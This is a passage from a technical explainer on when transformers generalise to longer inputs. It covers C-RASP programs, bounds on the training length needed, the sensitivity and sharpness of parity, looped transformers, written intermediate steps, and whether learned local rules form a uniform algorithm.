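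Counting explains the difference. Let d be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In a bbaa block, d is −1 after the first b and again after the first a. These two situations always alternate, so a transformer can tell which one it is in by comparing how often each has occurred. In the other language, d is 1 after the first a of every block, but it returns to 1 after a b only in aabb blocks. The counts of these two situations differ by an amount that depends on how many ab blocks came before, so comparing them does not show which situation the transformer is in.

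The team trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 languages. If a language had a C-RASP program, the networks stayed almost perfect on strings of up to 500 symbols. Otherwise, they soon failed as the strings got longer. However, the researchers removed the position codes and put a separator after each symbol, so the transformer couldn't just look at the last few symbols. In the language with aabb blocks, for example, the last three symbols identify the current state. They also chose the network size that did best on the longest strings and highlighted the best run, so the results show what transformers can learn but not how reliably they learn it.

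### How long do the training examples have to be?

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on the length at which generalisation begins, which Huang and colleagues had not specified. The bounds are for transformers with one or two layers. They show that a short string can stand in for a long one with about the same proportions of symbols, so two networks that agree on all short strings must nearly agree on long ones. This length increases with the size of the weights.

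Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that no general formula can give the training length needed to generalise to longer strings for C-RASP programs that count in two or more stages. Such a program can be written to accept only strings whose symbol counts solve a given equation in whole numbers. The smallest positive solution of x² − 61y² = 1, for example, has x = 1,766,319,049. A program that accepts only strings encoding this solution behaves like one that rejects everything until a string has more than a billion symbols. A formula for the required training length would let us decide whether any such equation has a solution, which mathematicians have proved impossible. A bound exists with fixed precision, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

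Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also take the number of examples into account. Their learner draws fixed-precision weights at random until a setting fits all the data. With N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s letters, its error on longer strings is at most

constant / (N × a(K)),

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with a chance of 1/s. C is a length at which any difference between the learned network and the target must already have shown up. For s = 2 and C = 15, a(15) is 1/32,768 and a(30) is about 0.57. Doubling the length from 15 to 30 therefore does as much for the bound as about 19,000 times more examples. Beyond 30, extra length can improve it by less than a factor of two.

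The constant also reflects a simplicity bias. When a large transformer learns a function that a small one can compute, the number of examples it needs depends less on its size than a standard bound implies. The large network can contain the small one in many equivalent ways, so random weights are more likely to produce it.

### Why parity is hard to find

A transformer can represent parity, but training usually fails to find a solution that works for longer strings. Theories about what transformers can represent therefore do not fully explain why parity is hard for them. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this failure to how precisely the weights must be set.

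Their measure is average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For a string of n bits, parity has a sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The question "is the first bit 1?" has a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity of a majority vote grows with √n and is about 8 at 100 bits, compared with 100 for parity.

A transformer that averages its inputs has trouble computing highly sensitive functions such as parity. Two strings of 100 bits with 50 and 51 ones have opposite parities, but their averages differ by only 0.01. The network has to amplify this difference with large weights or with the rescaling in layer normalisation, and at least one of these has to increase as strings get longer. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, weight decay reduced the weights of networks that had learned parity, but the amplification by layer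 normalisation rose exponentially, so a small weight norm does not rule out a very fragile solution.

The main theorem concerns sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to all the weights. If the answers are 1 and −1, the sharpness of a wide transformer that computes parity approaches at least about 1 as the strings grow, however small the change to the weights. Replacing every answer with 0, halfway between the two, would also produce an average squared change of 1. So even if some setting of the weights computes parity at every length, a tiny random change to those weights causes large errors on long enough strings.

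Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but stayed much lower for the other functions. They also trained transformers on parts of random ten-bit functions. The networks learned functions that were less sensitive than the originals, and new networks trained on these learned functions had flatter solutions than networks trained on the originals. The theorem describes the solutions, not how training reaches them, and it applies to transformers in which every position can see the whole input. It is consistent with the finding that random weights also rarely produce functions as sensitive as parity.

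### Loops and written steps

Repeating layers changes which programs are short. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained looped transformers on copying, parity and addition, varying the number of repetitions with the problem. The looped transformers handled longer inputs better than the baseline methods. Each repetition only has to carry out one step, and that step has a short RASP-L program.

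Writing out intermediate steps also creates a loop. For parity, the next state depends only on the previous state and one input bit, so each step's sensitivity stays small however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that, with the steps written out, sharpness increased little even at lengths of around 300.

But written steps don't make every algorithm easy to learn. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that if the steps use a fixed set of symbols and follow a C-RASP program, the whole procedure can solve only problems in TC⁰. A transformer with written steps can in principle simulate any computer, but for problems outside TC⁰ this theory doesn't guarantee that what it learns will work on inputs longer than those in training.

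Two obstacles are finding the right place in a long text and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. To address the first, Kraus and colleagues label each memory cell with a symbol used as a label nowhere else, much like the index hints for addition. The set of symbols therefore has to grow with the size of the problem.

The transformer gets around the second obstacle by recording changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and then becomes 1, 0 and 1. A list of these values is useful only if the transformer can tell which came last. If it writes "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1" instead, it can count two changes to 1 and one away from 1, so the current value must be 1. Counting the changes doesn't require knowing their order, and transformers count well.

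Kraus and colleagues prove that an idealised learner using both devices can simulate any computer at longer lengths, with the written steps growing only in proportion to the running time. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch with ordinary written steps failed on longer versions of parity, logical formulas and permutations. Signposts and recorded changes improved the results, and similar formats helped existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

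### When do many local rules form an algorithm?

Many local rules can count as one algorithm if a short program generates them all, as in a uniform family of circuits. For example, a circuit can add two binary numbers without a loop. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right creates a carry and every column in between passes it on. The circuit can check all these possibilities at once. For 64-bit numbers, that takes 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 checks. Each check is a small local rule, but a program of a few lines can list them all for numbers of any length.

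If one program didn't have to generate the circuits for all input lengths, the circuits could solve problems that no program can. For example, the circuit for length n could ignore its input and always output whether the nth computer program eventually stops. Each circuit would be trivial, but a program that generated all of them would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A trained transformer passes this test too easily. It uses the same weights for every input length, so the program that generates its circuits can contain all the weights. A more useful question is how much shorter the generating program can be than the full list of rules. For a network such as OthelloGPT, researchers could extract the rules for half the squares, find a short program that generates them, and use it to predict the rules for the other squares. They would then replace the network's units with the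 predicted rules and check its answers. The program's length would include every exception it has to list, but not the order of the units, because shuffling units within a layer doesn't change what the network computes.

They could also vary the size of the task. There are 360 patterns that make an Othello move legal on a 6 × 6 board, 1,036 on the usual 8 × 8 board and 2,256 on a 10 × 10 board, and the same short program lists all of them. If a program derived from networks trained on the two smaller boards also predicted the rules in a network trained on the largest, the rules would form a family in the sense of circuit theory. If each network had its own unrelated rules, the rules would be closer to a lookup table.

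The rules must also be right on every input, including at positions that are rare in training. Length generalisation tests part of this, because the same weights have to work on inputs longer than any in training. But a network whose rules follow a single pattern up to the training length can still fail the test because it has never trained on the later position codes.

Modular addition already nearly passes the full test, because one trigonometric formula covers every frequency and McCracken and colleagues' networks roughly followed the predicted pattern across many moduli.
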